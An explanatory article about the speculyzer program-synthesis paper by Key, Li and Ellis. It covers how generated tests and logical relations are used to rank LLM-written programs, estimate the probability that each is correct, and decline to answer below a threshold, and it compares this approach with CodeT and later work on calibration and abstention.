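# "Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis" by Darren Key, Wen-Ding Li and Kevin Ellis

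## The problem of trusting code written by a language model

*Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* is a research paper by Darren Key, Wen-Ding Li and Kevin Ellis of Cornell University about program synthesis, the automatic production of a program from a description of what it should do. In the paper, a large language model writes the program from a description in ordinary English. Such models produce both correct and incorrect code, and the incorrect code often looks just as good. Key, Li and Ellis built a system called speculyzer, short for "Specification Synthesizer", which estimates the probability that a generated program is correct and can return nothing when no program scores high enough.

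Key, Li and Ellis motivate the system with a thought experiment about GitHub, the website where programmers share code and file reports of bugs and missing features, called issues. Imagine a system that fixes 75% of these issues correctly and returns plausible code with subtle bugs for the other 25%. They think that engineers would refuse to use it because they couldn't tell which fixes were wrong. An engineer who received 100 fixes would have to read all of them closely enough to catch a subtle bug, or else let about 25 bugs into the product. Suppose that each correct fix saves her an hour. The system then saves 75 hours per 100 issues, but she loses all of that time if each of the 25 bugs takes three hours to trace and repair.

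Key, Li and Ellis therefore conclude that no answer is better than a wrong one. A wrong answer adds to the work the engineer already had. But which is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. Someone who wants a rough draft and means to rewrite it anyway may prefer a flawed suggestion to none.

The 75% figure is now low. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0% in June 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. It also cites an audit of the benchmark's 30 top-ranked systems, which found that about one in five of the "solved" fixes were wrong but had passed weak tests.

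### Formal specifications and plain English

Older program synthesizers largely avoided this problem because their users described the task in a form that a computer could check. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) note in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* that classical work specified programs by logical constraints or by examples of inputs and outputs. A classic synthesizer searches for a program that satisfies such a specification. Any program it returns is certain to match the specification, and the user is told if it finds none.

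In *Non-Canonical Tasks in Synthesis and Learning*, a talk that covered speculyzer, Ellis (2023) gave two examples of tools that check whether a program satisfies a specification, written "program ⊢ specification". Synquid takes a type with logical conditions, which might require the output to be a sorted list with the same elements as the input. FlashFill, a spreadsheet tool, takes pairs such as "Cornell University" and "C.U." and looks for a program that turns the first into the second. The check guarantees only what the specification states. A program that abbreviates two sample names correctly can still get a third wrong, and writing a logical specification that rules out every such error takes skill.

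A language model offers no comparable check. It defines a probability distribution over programs given a piece of English, which Ellis writes as Pr[program | natural language], and a very probable program can still do the wrong thing. Nobody can add the check afterwards, because a computer cannot verify a program against an English sentence. Ellis calls this the "Trust Conundrum". Trust comes from verification, which needs a formal specification, but the user has supplied an informal one.

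An English description can leave a programming task ambiguous. Austin and colleagues found an example in their own data, a request for a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle". On a grid of two rows and three columns, the answer is six if only the unit squares count, and eight if the two larger squares count as well. No checker could judge a program for this task until somebody had decided which answer was right.

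In the September 2022 version of the paper, Key, Li and Ellis concede that their approach can never earn the same trust as a classic synthesizer working from hand-written logic, but they defend using English because it is more accessible than logic. Ellis said more bluntly in his talk that no neural system for turning English into code will reach an error rate of zero. He also pointed out that researchers usually judge synthesizers by their success rate at a fixed amount of computing time, and he proposed the further task of predicting whether a synthesizer deserves trust on a given problem.

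### Sampling, benchmarks and the pass@1 score

A language model builds its output piece by piece and picks each piece partly at random, so the same request can yield a different program every time. Researchers call each output a sample. Speculyzer relies on drawing many samples for each problem. They come from two models in OpenAI's Codex family, the smaller Cushman and the larger Davinci.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in a test set with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample was correct for 70.2% of them. The difficulty was therefore often in identifying which sample was correct.

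That test set was HumanEval, one of the two benchmarks in the speculyzer paper. It has 164 Python problems, each with a short description of a function and a set of tests, 7.7 on average. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub has solutions to many published exercises, and those solutions may be in the training data of a model trained on GitHub.

The other benchmark is MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Austin and colleagues paid workers to write its 974 small tasks, each with three tests. The descriptions are typically one sentence long, and the median solution has five lines. According to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of the field, MBPP relies more on loops and conditionals, while HumanEval's descriptions can be more complex.

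Some MBPP questions were vague or odd, so Austin and colleagues edited and checked a subset by hand. They counted 426 questions in it, while the cleaned version that Key, Li and Ellis used has 427. On 100 problems that appear in both the original and edited versions, Austin and colleagues' model solved 63% with the original wording and 79% after the edits, so a good part of its apparent failure had come from the questions.

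Both benchmarks have become too easy for the best models of 2026. Michels and colleagues report that frontier models score 95% or higher on each. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists HumanEval among the benchmarks on which top systems soon reached nearly identical scores.

The tests that come with a benchmark are its ground-truth tests. Speculyzer chooses a program without access to them, and the experimenters then use them to decide whether the choice was correct. They are an imperfect measure of correctness, since a wrong program can pass three tests by luck. Speculyzer's method depends on separate tests that the language model writes itself.

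The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which the one program returned passes the ground-truth tests. The table shows three HumanEval problems for which Chen and colleagues published success rates. The middle column gives the success rate p, and the last column gives the chance that at least one of 100 samples passes, calculated as 1 − (1 − p)^100.

| Problem | Chance that one sample passes | Chance that at least one of 100 passes |
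|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 0.9 | over 0.999 |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | over 0.999 |
| Decode a string scrambled in groups of three letters | 0.005 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.80 |

A system that returns a random sample has an expected pass@1 of 36% on these problems. One that draws 100 samples and always picks a correct one if any exists would reach 80%. Reranking is meant to close that gap by scoring the samples and returning the best. Chen and colleagues tried a simple form of it on a version of Codex with extra training, returning the sample with the highest average probability per token. This raised the score on all of HumanEval from 37.7% to 44.5%. Choosing samples with the ground-truth tests would have raised it to 77.5%, so reranking by the model's probabilities gave only a small part of the possible improvement.

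Pass@1 counts both blanks and wrong answers as failures. In the GitHub example, a system with 75 correct fixes and 25 buggy ones scores 75%, and so does a system with 75 correct fixes and 25 blanks, although the engineer could use only the second without reading everything. Anyone who builds a system only to raise pass@1 therefore has no reason to let it decline to answer.

### What the authors set out to achieve

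Key, Li and Ellis aim for what they call calibration, explainability and accuracy. Calibration means that the system's stated probabilities match how often its programs are correct, so about 80% of the programs it rates at 80% should be correct. An engineer could then set a minimum probability for accepting a program, higher for a payment system than for a throwaway script. Explainability means giving the user something readable that shows what the program does, so that she can reject it if it does the wrong thing. Accuracy means that the system should still find correct programs about as often as the best rival methods do.

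Each aim limits how a system can meet the others. A system that always declines to answer never makes a mistake, and only the accuracy requirement rules it out. Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. If 75% of the imaginary GitHub system's fixes were correct, it could attach "75%" to every fix and be perfectly calibrated, but the engineer still wouldn't know which fixes to check. To help the engineer choose, the probabilities have to differ between good programs and bad ones.

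One could train a second neural network to estimate the probability that a program written by the first is correct. Key, Li and Ellis object that one inscrutable network cannot guarantee another. A user who cannot tell why the first network produced a program also cannot tell why the second rated it highly. They argue that the estimate should rely partly on properties that a computer can check and a person can read. For a function that removes the even numbers from a list, one such property is that the output contains no even numbers. Running the function on a sample list shows whether the property holds for that list, and the user can read the property to judge whether it describes what she wanted.

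Speculyzer does not guarantee that a program is correct either, and its final probability is a statistical estimate. A neural network writes both the programs and the properties used to check them, and it can misinterpret a request the same way both times. But running the code settles whether a program satisfies a property on a given input, without relying on the network to judge that.

A network's estimate of whether its own answer is right can still be informative. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which Key, Li and Ellis describe as complementary to their work, tested such estimates on trivia, arithmetic, math word problems and HumanEval programming problems, among other tasks. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability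 it gave to "true" as its confidence.

The results depended heavily on the prompt. With 20 worked examples in it, the confidence of the largest model (52 billion parameters) matched outcomes reasonably well. Without examples, the match was poor and the probabilities were often near 50%. Showing the model five of its samples before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and other long answers than for short ones. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models were worse at judging whether their own samples were correct than at judging those of smaller models, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own samples as plausible.

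Their method applies more widely than speculyzer's, since it also covers trivia questions, where there is nothing to run. On code, however, it does not use the evidence from running the program. It also gives the user only a number, with no test that she could read and dispute. The two kinds of evidence can be combined, and Ellis's slides list low model probability as one of the signs that count against a program in speculyzer.

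### Versions and authors

*Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* was first posted in September 2022 under the title *I Speak, You Verify*. In that version, speculyzer accompanied its chosen program with a "certificate", a checkable statement that was true of the program and false of most of the other samples. The term was rather strong, because a statement can be true of a program that is wrong. The October 2023 revision, which took the present title, replaced certificates with explanations and added calibrated probabilities and a study of how people responded to the explanations. The claim about accuracy also became more modest. In 2022 Key, Li and Ellis wrote that they had improved on the best published results for HumanEval, while in the later abstract they wrote that the method maintains state-of-the-art accuracy.

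In 2025 the paper went to three workshops at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, with Li now as first author. The workshops were Human-AI Coevolution, VerifAI: AI Verification in the Wild, and Deep Learning for Code (DL4C).

Ellis had worked on program synthesis for years before speculyzer. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, lists him among the alumni of one of its programming research groups. His best-known earlier system is *DreamCoder* (2020), which learns to write programs by alternating between solving problems and two kinds of "sleep". In one, it turns pieces of its past solutions into new building blocks for its programming language. In the other, it trains a neural network on problems it has made up.

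## Checking generated programs against generated tests

Speculyzer has the language model write 100 programs for a problem, then separately prompts the same model for checkable specifications, or specs. It runs every program on every spec, and a small statistical model turns the results into a score for each program. Key and colleagues illustrate the prompts with an MBPP problem called sub_list, which asks for a function that subtracts two lists element by element, so that [2, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 1] give [1, 2, 0].

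### Two kinds of spec

An input-output test pairs one input with its expected output. To generate one, speculyzer prompts the model with the function's name and description, a placeholder for the code, the comment "Check if sub_list works", and the first few characters of a Python test. The model completes the line with an input and an output. Speculyzer draws 100 completions and keeps every distinct one-line test. The prompt contains no finished program, so the model cannot copy a bug from the code into the test.

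A logical relation describes how the output must relate to the input without stating the output. The prompt for generating these relations starts with worked examples, two for the Cushman model and five for Davinci, which accepts longer prompts. One example tests a function that repeats every vowel in a string by checking that the output has twice as many vowels as the input. An incorrect function can still satisfy such a relation, for example by putting all the extra vowels at the end of the string.

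A relation is meant to hold for every possible input, but speculyzer checks it by running the program, which it can only do on finitely many inputs. The model therefore writes some sample inputs along with the relation, and a program passes if the relation holds for those. The program may still violate the relation on other inputs. Key and colleagues point out that other tools could do this step, such as a fuzzer, which automatically generates many inputs, or a formal verifier, which tries to prove that a property always holds.

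### A small example

The table below shows the sub_list example with four programs and four specs instead of a hundred of each. Programs A and B are correct but use different code. Program C subtracts the first list from the second. Program D removes from the first list everything that also appears in the second, which is a different reading of "subtract".

| Spec | A and B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
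| [2, 3, 1] minus [1, 1, 1] gives [1, 2, 0] | pass | fail: [−1, −2, 0] | fail: [2, 3] |
| [5, 5] minus [5, 5] gives [0, 0] | pass | pass | fail: [ ] |
| [4, 1] minus [1, 2] gives [3, 1] | fail: [3, −1] | fail: [−3, 1] | fail: [4] |
| Output is as long as each input, checked on [1, 2, 3, 4] and [10, 9, 8, 7] | pass | pass | pass |
| Input-output pass rate | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Relation pass rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
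| Cluster size | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The third test is wrong, since 1 minus 2 is −1. Every program fails it, so it doesn't change their order.

Program D passes the relation only because the two sample lists have no element in common, so it returns the first list whole and the lengths match. If both lists are [5, 5], D returns an empty list and fails the relation. The relation that Codex wrote for this problem in the paper also checks that each element of the output equals the difference of the two inputs, which would have caught both C and D. But that check amounts to writing the solution again inside the test.

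### From test results to a score

Speculyzer describes each program by a short list of numbers, called features. The last rows of the table show three of them: the share of input-output tests the program passes, the share of relations it passes, and the size of its cluster, the group of programs that pass and fail exactly the same specs. A large cluster counts in a program's favour because it means the model often generated programs that behave the same way.

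The ranks of these numbers among the sampled programs are also features. Program A passes only two of its three input-output tests, but the third test is wrong, so no correct program could pass more. Its rank shows that no other sampled program passes more either.

The last feature is the probability that the language model gave to the program's text. A long program has a low total probability simply because it has more pieces, each with a probability below one, so Speculyzer takes the logarithm of the total and divides it by the program's length.

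A logistic regression combines the features:

P(p is correct) = σ(θ · φ(p) + θ₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here φ(p) is the list of features of program p, θ is a list with one weight per feature, and θ₀ is a constant. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a sum of 0 becomes 50% and a sum of 2 becomes about 88%. Speculyzer returns the program with the highest result and uses that result as the probability that the program is correct.

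To set the weights, Key and colleagues take problems with ground-truth tests, label every sampled program by whether it passes them, and choose the weights that make those labels most probable. In the 2022 version they used ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the data, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every tenth had been used for testing. They also tried a small neural network in place of the weighted sum, but it did worse, which they attributed to the small datasets. In that version, both kinds of spec improved the ranking, and input-output tests alone worked better than relations alone.

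### CodeT, a similar system without training

In *CODET*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) at Microsoft describe a very similar system developed at the same time. They also had Codex write 100 programs for a problem, prompted it separately for tests, and grouped the programs that passed the same tests. CodeT uses only input-output tests, up to 500 per problem. It scores a group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. In the sub_list example, the group of A and B scores 2 × 2 = 4, C scores 1 and D scores 0. The formula has no weights to learn, so CodeT does not need problems with ground-truth tests to train on.

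In their experiments, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the square root of the number of programs because they thought passing more tests was better evidence than having more programs. This can change which group scores highest. For a HumanEval problem about removing the vowels from a text, 31 correct programs passed 170 tests, and 41 programs that didn't handle capital letters passed 147. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests gives the incorrect group the higher score, 6,027 to 5,270. With the square root, the correct group scores higher, by about 947 to 941.

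CodeT ranks programs better with both counts than with either alone. With Davinci on HumanEval, its pass@1 was 55.9% when ranking by the number of programs alone, 58.4% by tests alone, and 65.8% by the combined score. The right balance between the two may well differ between sets of problems, and speculyzer's regression can learn it from data.

### Results on HumanEval and MBPP

The table gives pass@1 with Davinci.

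| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 37.5% | 44.6% |
| CodeT | 74.8% | 67.7% |
| Speculyzer, trained on the other benchmark | 76% | 68% |
| Speculyzer, trained on the same benchmark | 85.7% | 70.5% |
| Always a correct sample, if one exists | 92.1% | 84.8% |

CodeT's figure of 74.8% is higher than the 65.8% in its main results because the prompts differed. Many HumanEval descriptions include a few example inputs and outputs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed these examples for their main experiments but included them in an extra experiment, reported in an appendix, which produced the 74.8%. Speculyzer's prompts keep the examples, so the higher figure is the right one to compare it with.

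The examples hardly helped Davinci write programs, raising its score for a single program from 47.0% to 47.6%. They helped CodeT much more because the model could reuse them in its tests, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues warn that the examples include real test cases from the benchmark. Speculyzer has the same advantage on HumanEval, so its 85.7% probably overstates how well it would do from a description alone.

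Speculyzer gains less on MBPP, whose descriptions contain no examples, than on HumanEval. It closes about 64% of the gap between a random sample and a perfect choice on MBPP, compared with 88% on HumanEval. The lack of examples may not be the only reason. In 2022, Key and colleagues' system also beat their own implementation of CodeT by more on HumanEval than on MBPP, although both systems saw the same examples. They suggested that this was because HumanEval's problems are cleaner.

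The random sample is also a rather weak baseline. In the 2022 experiments, both teams sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes the programs more varied but often less accurate. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, Davinci's single program was correct for 47.6% of HumanEval problems with the examples included and 58.1% of MBPP problems. Compared with those results, speculyzer adds about 38 percentage points on HumanEval and 12 on MBPP, and it has to sample 100 programs and several hundred specs.

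Most of its lead over CodeT depends on training with labelled problems of the same kind. When Key and colleagues trained the weights on one benchmark and tested them on the other, the lead shrank from about 11 points to 1 on HumanEval and from about 3 points to less than half a point on MBPP. Such small differences mean little, especially because the CodeT figures match those in the CodeT paper and so probably come from different samples.

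Between the 2022 and 2023 versions of the paper, the HumanEval score rose from 78% to 86% with training on HumanEval but stayed at 76% with training on MBPP. A company that wanted the full benefit of training on its own code would therefore need a collection of similar problems with tests it trusted. Without one, it could use CodeT's formula and expect about the same accuracy as from training on dissimilar problems.

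### When programs and tests share a mistake

Both systems rely on wrong programs and wrong tests seldom agreeing. More specifically, Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume that the programs and tests are independent samples and that two wrong programs rarely behave alike by chance. The mistaken test in the sub_list example was harmless because no program returned [3, 1]. If the model had usually taken the subtraction to go the other way, most programs would resemble C, most tests would give C's outputs as correct, and C would win by a wide margin. Separate prompts for programs and tests do not prevent this, because the same model misreads the same description each time.

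Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested CodeT on HumanEval with Codex's smaller Cushman model. For 53 of the 164 problems, the model had written a correct program but CodeT ranked another group of programs first. They attributed about 20% of these cases to issues such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem.

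One such problem asks for the smallest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list. Sixteen wrong programs that passed 102 tests ranked above seven correct ones that passed 96. The wrong program shown in the paper starts a new stretch whenever its running total falls below zero, which is the method for finding the largest sum. For [−1, −2], it returns −2 instead of −3, the sum of both numbers.

An ambiguous description can cause the same trouble. The problem sort_array asks for a list in ascending order if the "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The intended sum is the first value plus the last, but some programs added up every value in the list. For [2, 1, 4], the intended sum is 6, so the result should be [4, 2, 1], but adding all three values gives 7 and therefore [1, 2, 4]. Four programs with the unintended reading passed 138 tests, and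 three with the intended reading passed 158. CodeT scored the wrong group higher, 276 to 274.

Newer models also tend to repeat their mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) took programs from twelve models on 224 contest-style problems and compared the number of tests that two programs both failed with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail three of ten tests, chance predicts 0.9 shared failures on average. The real overlap was about two standard deviations higher, which in this example would mean more than two shared failures.

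The overlap was greatest between programs from the same model, and speculyzer takes all its programs from one model. Nogueira and colleagues also simulated a majority vote among five programs, which raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the vote achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. But two programs can fail the same test with different wrong answers, so these figures do not measure how often a wrong test would agree with both.

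In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and favoured faults that few of the benchmark's own tests exposed. Each model then wrote tests, either from the task description alone or in the same conversation as the faulty code. A test caught a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written from the description alone caught 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code.

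Asking the models to reason step by step, or to check their own tests, did not remove the effect. In many cases, the tests written from the description alone triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others, yet they caught more faults. Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that the difference is probably in the expected outputs, because a model that has seen the faulty code is more likely to write the code's wrong answer into the test.

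Speculyzer avoids that problem by keeping finished code out of its test prompts. Even so, 25% is low for the better method. The faults were hard ones, and speculyzer has many more tests per problem, but extra tests from the same model will not help much if they repeat the same misunderstanding.

### Filtering out bad tests

Many generated tests are wrong. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that tests from three AI systems produced 151 errors when run on code from HumanEval, and that many of them had the wrong expected output. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues found in *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) that only 35–51% of tests from a Google Gemma model were valid on one harder benchmark, and 54–73% of those from an Alibaba Qwen model were valid on another.

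Their remedy, ConVerTest, generates each test in two steps. The model first writes only the input, then completes the test several times, and the system keeps the most common completion. Meanwhile, the model writes several programs and revises each after answering questions about its possible flaws. ConVerTest picks the best program with CodeT's score and discards every test that this program fails. This raised the share of valid tests by up to 39%. Voting removes occasional slips, but it cannot correct an error that the model makes most of the time. And if the chosen program is wrong, ConVerTest will discard the tests that would have revealed the error.

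In *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) select programs without generated tests. Their system first removes every program that fails the examples in the problem statement. It then groups the remaining programs by symbolic execution, which analyses what a program does with unknown inputs. To compare two programs, a solver searches for an input on which they differ, and the system treats them as equivalent if the solver finds none within a time limit. The system returns a program from the largest group. This search can expose differences that a few sample inputs would miss, but it cannot show that the programs in a large group are correct.

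With ten samples from each of seven fairly small models, a randomly chosen program was correct on average for 75.4% of the problems in HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. CodeT raised this to 79.3% and the new method to 82.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, the figures were 56.5%, 61.1% and 64.7%.

When Cho and colleagues left out the first step, their method lost 4.4 points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 on LiveCodeBench, which put it slightly below CodeT on both. The largest group also consisted mostly of wrong programs more often, in 64 cases rather than 35 on HumanEval+ and 151 rather than 78 on LiveCodeBench. The examples help because they come from whoever wrote the problem, so they can contradict a misreading that the model's programs all share.

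## Predicting correctness and declining to answer

A user can rely on speculyzer's decision to return a program or nothing only if its probabilities are accurate and differ between correct and incorrect programs.

### Calibration and telling right from wrong

A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p,

P(program is correct | score = p) = p

A limited number of programs is not enough to check calibration at every value of p, so researchers usually sort the programs into ten bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of programs that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of programs in each bin. A model that is always certain but correct only 20% of the time has an error of 0.8.

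A score that gives every Davinci program on HumanEval the average success rate of 37.5% is calibrated, but it can't help choose between them, just like the "75%" attached to every fix in the GitHub example. A score that gives 90% to every correct program and 60% to every incorrect one separates the two perfectly, even though it is badly calibrated.

A well-calibrated confidence score can be useless in real experiments too. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had models write 20 programs for each of 100 tasks. One of their confidence scores was the share of the 20 that passed the tests. Its calibration error was necessarily close to zero, but all 20 programs for a task had the same score, so it couldn't distinguish the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

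*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with Platt scaling, a common correction that uses a fitted logistic curve to convert raw scores into probabilities. When the raw score was an average over the whole output, some models' corrected scores were nearly identical for every sample.

Platt scaling cannot fix a poor ranking, because it fits a rising curve that changes the scores but not their order. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *When to Answer and When to Defer*, report that such corrections often bring probabilities closer to outcomes without ranking correct answers any higher, and a system needs a good ranking to decide when to abstain. Speculyzer's regression can change the order because it combines several features.

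Key and colleagues plot speculyzer's probabilities against the share of programs that were correct, and do the same for the probabilities that Codex gave to the programs' text. Speculyzer's probabilities match the outcomes better. But the paper gives no calibration error or other summary statistic, so it is hard to tell how much better they are or to compare the result with later work.

### Choosing a threshold

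The user sets a threshold, written τ. If no program for a problem scores at least τ, speculyzer returns nothing. Key and colleagues measure the result with two ratios:

precision = problems answered correctly / problems answered

recall = problems answered correctly / problems with at least one correct sample

Recall is measured only on problems where at least one of the 100 samples is correct, since no selection method could solve the others. On HumanEval, 100% recall would therefore mean solving 92.1% of the problems. Raising τ usually improves precision, but it lowers recall or leaves it unchanged.

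With Davinci on HumanEval, speculyzer reaches 90% precision at 90.7% recall. Its recall is 93.4% without a threshold and falls to 44.4% at 100% precision. On MBPP, recall is only 43% at 90% precision. The paper gives these results as rates. The approximate counts below come from multiplying the rates by the number of problems in each benchmark, 164 for HumanEval and 427 for MBPP.

| Benchmark and setting | Answered | Correct | Wrong |
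|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, no threshold | 164 | 141 | 23 |
| HumanEval, 90% precision | 152 | 137 | 15 |
| HumanEval, 100% precision | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| MBPP, no threshold | 427 | 301 | 126 |
| MBPP, 90% precision | 173 | 156 | 17 |

On HumanEval, the threshold for 90% precision removes only 12 answers, eight of them wrong. Removing the other 15 wrong answers also removes 70 correct ones. On MBPP, the threshold for 90% precision removes 109 wrong answers and 145 correct ones.

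Whether declining to answer is worthwhile depends on how much time a mistake takes up. Suppose, as in the GitHub example, that a correct program saves an engineer one hour, a wrong one loses her three, and a blank does neither. On HumanEval, she saves 72 hours without a threshold, 92 at 90% precision and 67 at 100%. On MBPP, she loses 77 hours without a threshold but saves 105 at 90% precision. If a wrong program loses her ten hours instead, only the 100% precision setting saves her any time on HumanEval. Key and colleagues therefore say that no single balance between precision and recall is right.

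The 2022 version of speculyzer had to withhold far more answers. On HumanEval, its recall was 82% without a threshold, 51% at 90% precision and 33% at 100% precision.

Adding a second kind of spec does not always help. With the smaller Cushman model, using input-output tests alone gave 33% recall at 90% precision on HumanEval, and adding logical relations lowered it to 28%. On MBPP, recall fell from 25% to 18%. Cushman's relations may be less reliable, and the regression may have too few problems to learn to give them little weight.

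### How much the zero-error result shows

Key and colleagues point out in the 2022 version that the regression had not memorised the answers, because they used cross-validation. But they tried every possible threshold on the test results and read off the precision and recall at each. If the highest-scoring program is correct, a threshold just above the highest-scoring wrong program will always give zero errors, so the informative figure is the 44.4% recall at that point. A user would have to set the threshold before knowing which programs were wrong.

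Answering 67 questions in a row correctly would not show that the error rate is zero, even if the threshold had been fixed in advance. If the true rate is e, the chance of seeing no error in 67 answers is (1 − e)^67, which is 5% when e is 4.4%. At the 95% confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with about one wrong answer in 23. Allowing for the choice of threshold would raise this limit.

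"Correct" also means only that a program passes the benchmark's own tests. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) studied how many bugs those tests miss. They built EvalPlus, a system that prompts ChatGPT for difficult inputs and then makes many small changes to those inputs, such as removing or repeating an item in a list. It runs each generated program and the benchmark's reference solution on the inputs and compares the outputs. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, compared with 9.6 in HumanEval by their count.

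Liu and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the sorted elements common to two lists. ChatGPT's version sorted the elements but then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order. It passed all of HumanEval's original tests but failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1]. Across 26 models, the extra tests lowered measured success rates by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Liu and colleagues also found that some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong.

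MBPP has the same weakness, with only three tests per problem. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the EvalPlus version of MBPP has 35 times as many tests, and some of the original tasks have faulty tests.

Some of speculyzer's 67 "correct" programs may therefore contain bugs. The programs it rates highly have also passed many generated tests, so they may have fewer hidden bugs than the average sample. But the regression was also trained on results from the benchmark's tests, so its 80% estimates the chance that a program passes those tests.

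### Results on a different benchmark

A threshold is most useful if it still works on problems unlike those used to train the score. Key and colleagues tested this by training the score on one benchmark and testing it on the other. They summarised performance across all thresholds with the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Tested on | Trained on | Area under the curve |
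|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | HumanEval | 0.91 |
| HumanEval | MBPP | 0.77 |
| MBPP | MBPP | 0.74 |
| MBPP | HumanEval | 0.71 |

Key, Li and Ellis describe the results as similar, which is fair for MBPP, but the drop from 0.91 to 0.77 on HumanEval is large. In the 2022 version, the same change of training data lowered the area only from 0.79 to 0.75. So nearly all of the improvement since then depends on training on HumanEval, as it does for pass@1.

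The area also depends only on the order of the scores. It does not show whether a score that means an 80% chance of being correct on one benchmark means the same on the other, which matters to a user who sets a threshold by the stated probability.

### Using a larger model only for hard problems

When a model declines to answer, the problem can go to a larger model instead of a person. Key and colleagues also used the score to decide when to do this, passing a problem on when the smaller model seemed unlikely to have solved it. This roughly halved the number of queries to the larger model.

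The total cost falls by less than half, because the smaller model still writes programs and specs for the problems it passes on. The saving therefore depends on how much cheaper the smaller model is. Overconfidence also does harm, because if a wrong program from the smaller model gets a high score, the problem is never passed to the larger one.

### From a threshold to a guarantee

A threshold that gave 90% precision on past problems may give lower precision on new ones. In *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, Jeong, Kim and Park (2026) choose the threshold so that they can prove an upper limit on the error rate (1 minus precision) among answered problems.

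They first have the model solve a set of calibration problems with known solutions. They label each program correct or incorrect by running it on fuzzer-generated inputs and comparing its outputs with the reference solution's. For each threshold they try, they count how many of the accepted programs are wrong and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, as with the 4.4% limit above. They then look for the lowest threshold whose limit stays within the target. The calculation allows for trying several thresholds on the same data and for mistakes in labelling the programs.

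In the main experiments, the target was an error rate of at most 30%, with 90% confidence. The remaining 10% allows for the chance that the calibration set is unrepresentative. If no threshold meets the target, the method reports the lowest error limit it can support.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o on APPS, a set of Python problems, the error rate fell from 43% to 22% while the system answered 34% of the problems. The guarantee covers only a lenient definition of correctness, under which a program can fail up to 35% of the tests. A program that fails a third of its tests is of little use to most engineers. On APPS the lenient definition made little difference, since the error rate was 22.4% by that definition and 22.7% by the stricter pass@1 measure.

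A guarantee also needs enough calibration data. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's error rate was about 21% before any filtering, already below the 30% target. The method still answered only 16% of the problems on average, probably because a limit calculated from so few calibration problems is loose.

Jeong and colleagues also applied their method to programs selected by CodeT, using the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. On MBPP, the error rate fell from 50% to 15%, and the system answered 59% of problems. Half of the confidence score here came from the share of held-out tests that a program passed. If those tests came from the reference solution, as the calibration tests did, a user with a new problem would not have them.

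*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeRefuser, a system that decides whether a model should attempt a task. It aims to refuse a task if there is more than a 20% chance that three of the model's programs, picked at random, are all wrong. If each program is correct with probability p, that chance is (1 − p)^3, so the model should attempt the task only if at least about 42% of its programs are correct.

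CodeRefuser estimates this from 64 programs and 64 generated tests. It groups programs that give the same outputs and refuses to answer if no group is large enough. Another version refuses if the programs are spread too widely across groups. The 2022 version of speculyzer used a similar measure of spread as one of its features.

Correct programs can behave differently on invalid test inputs. For a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, one correct program might raise an error when n is negative while another returns 0. CodeRefuser therefore discards tests that make many programs crash or produce widely different outputs. It sets its thresholds using calibration tasks with trusted tests, and it guarantees a limit on the risk of accepting a task that the model cannot do.

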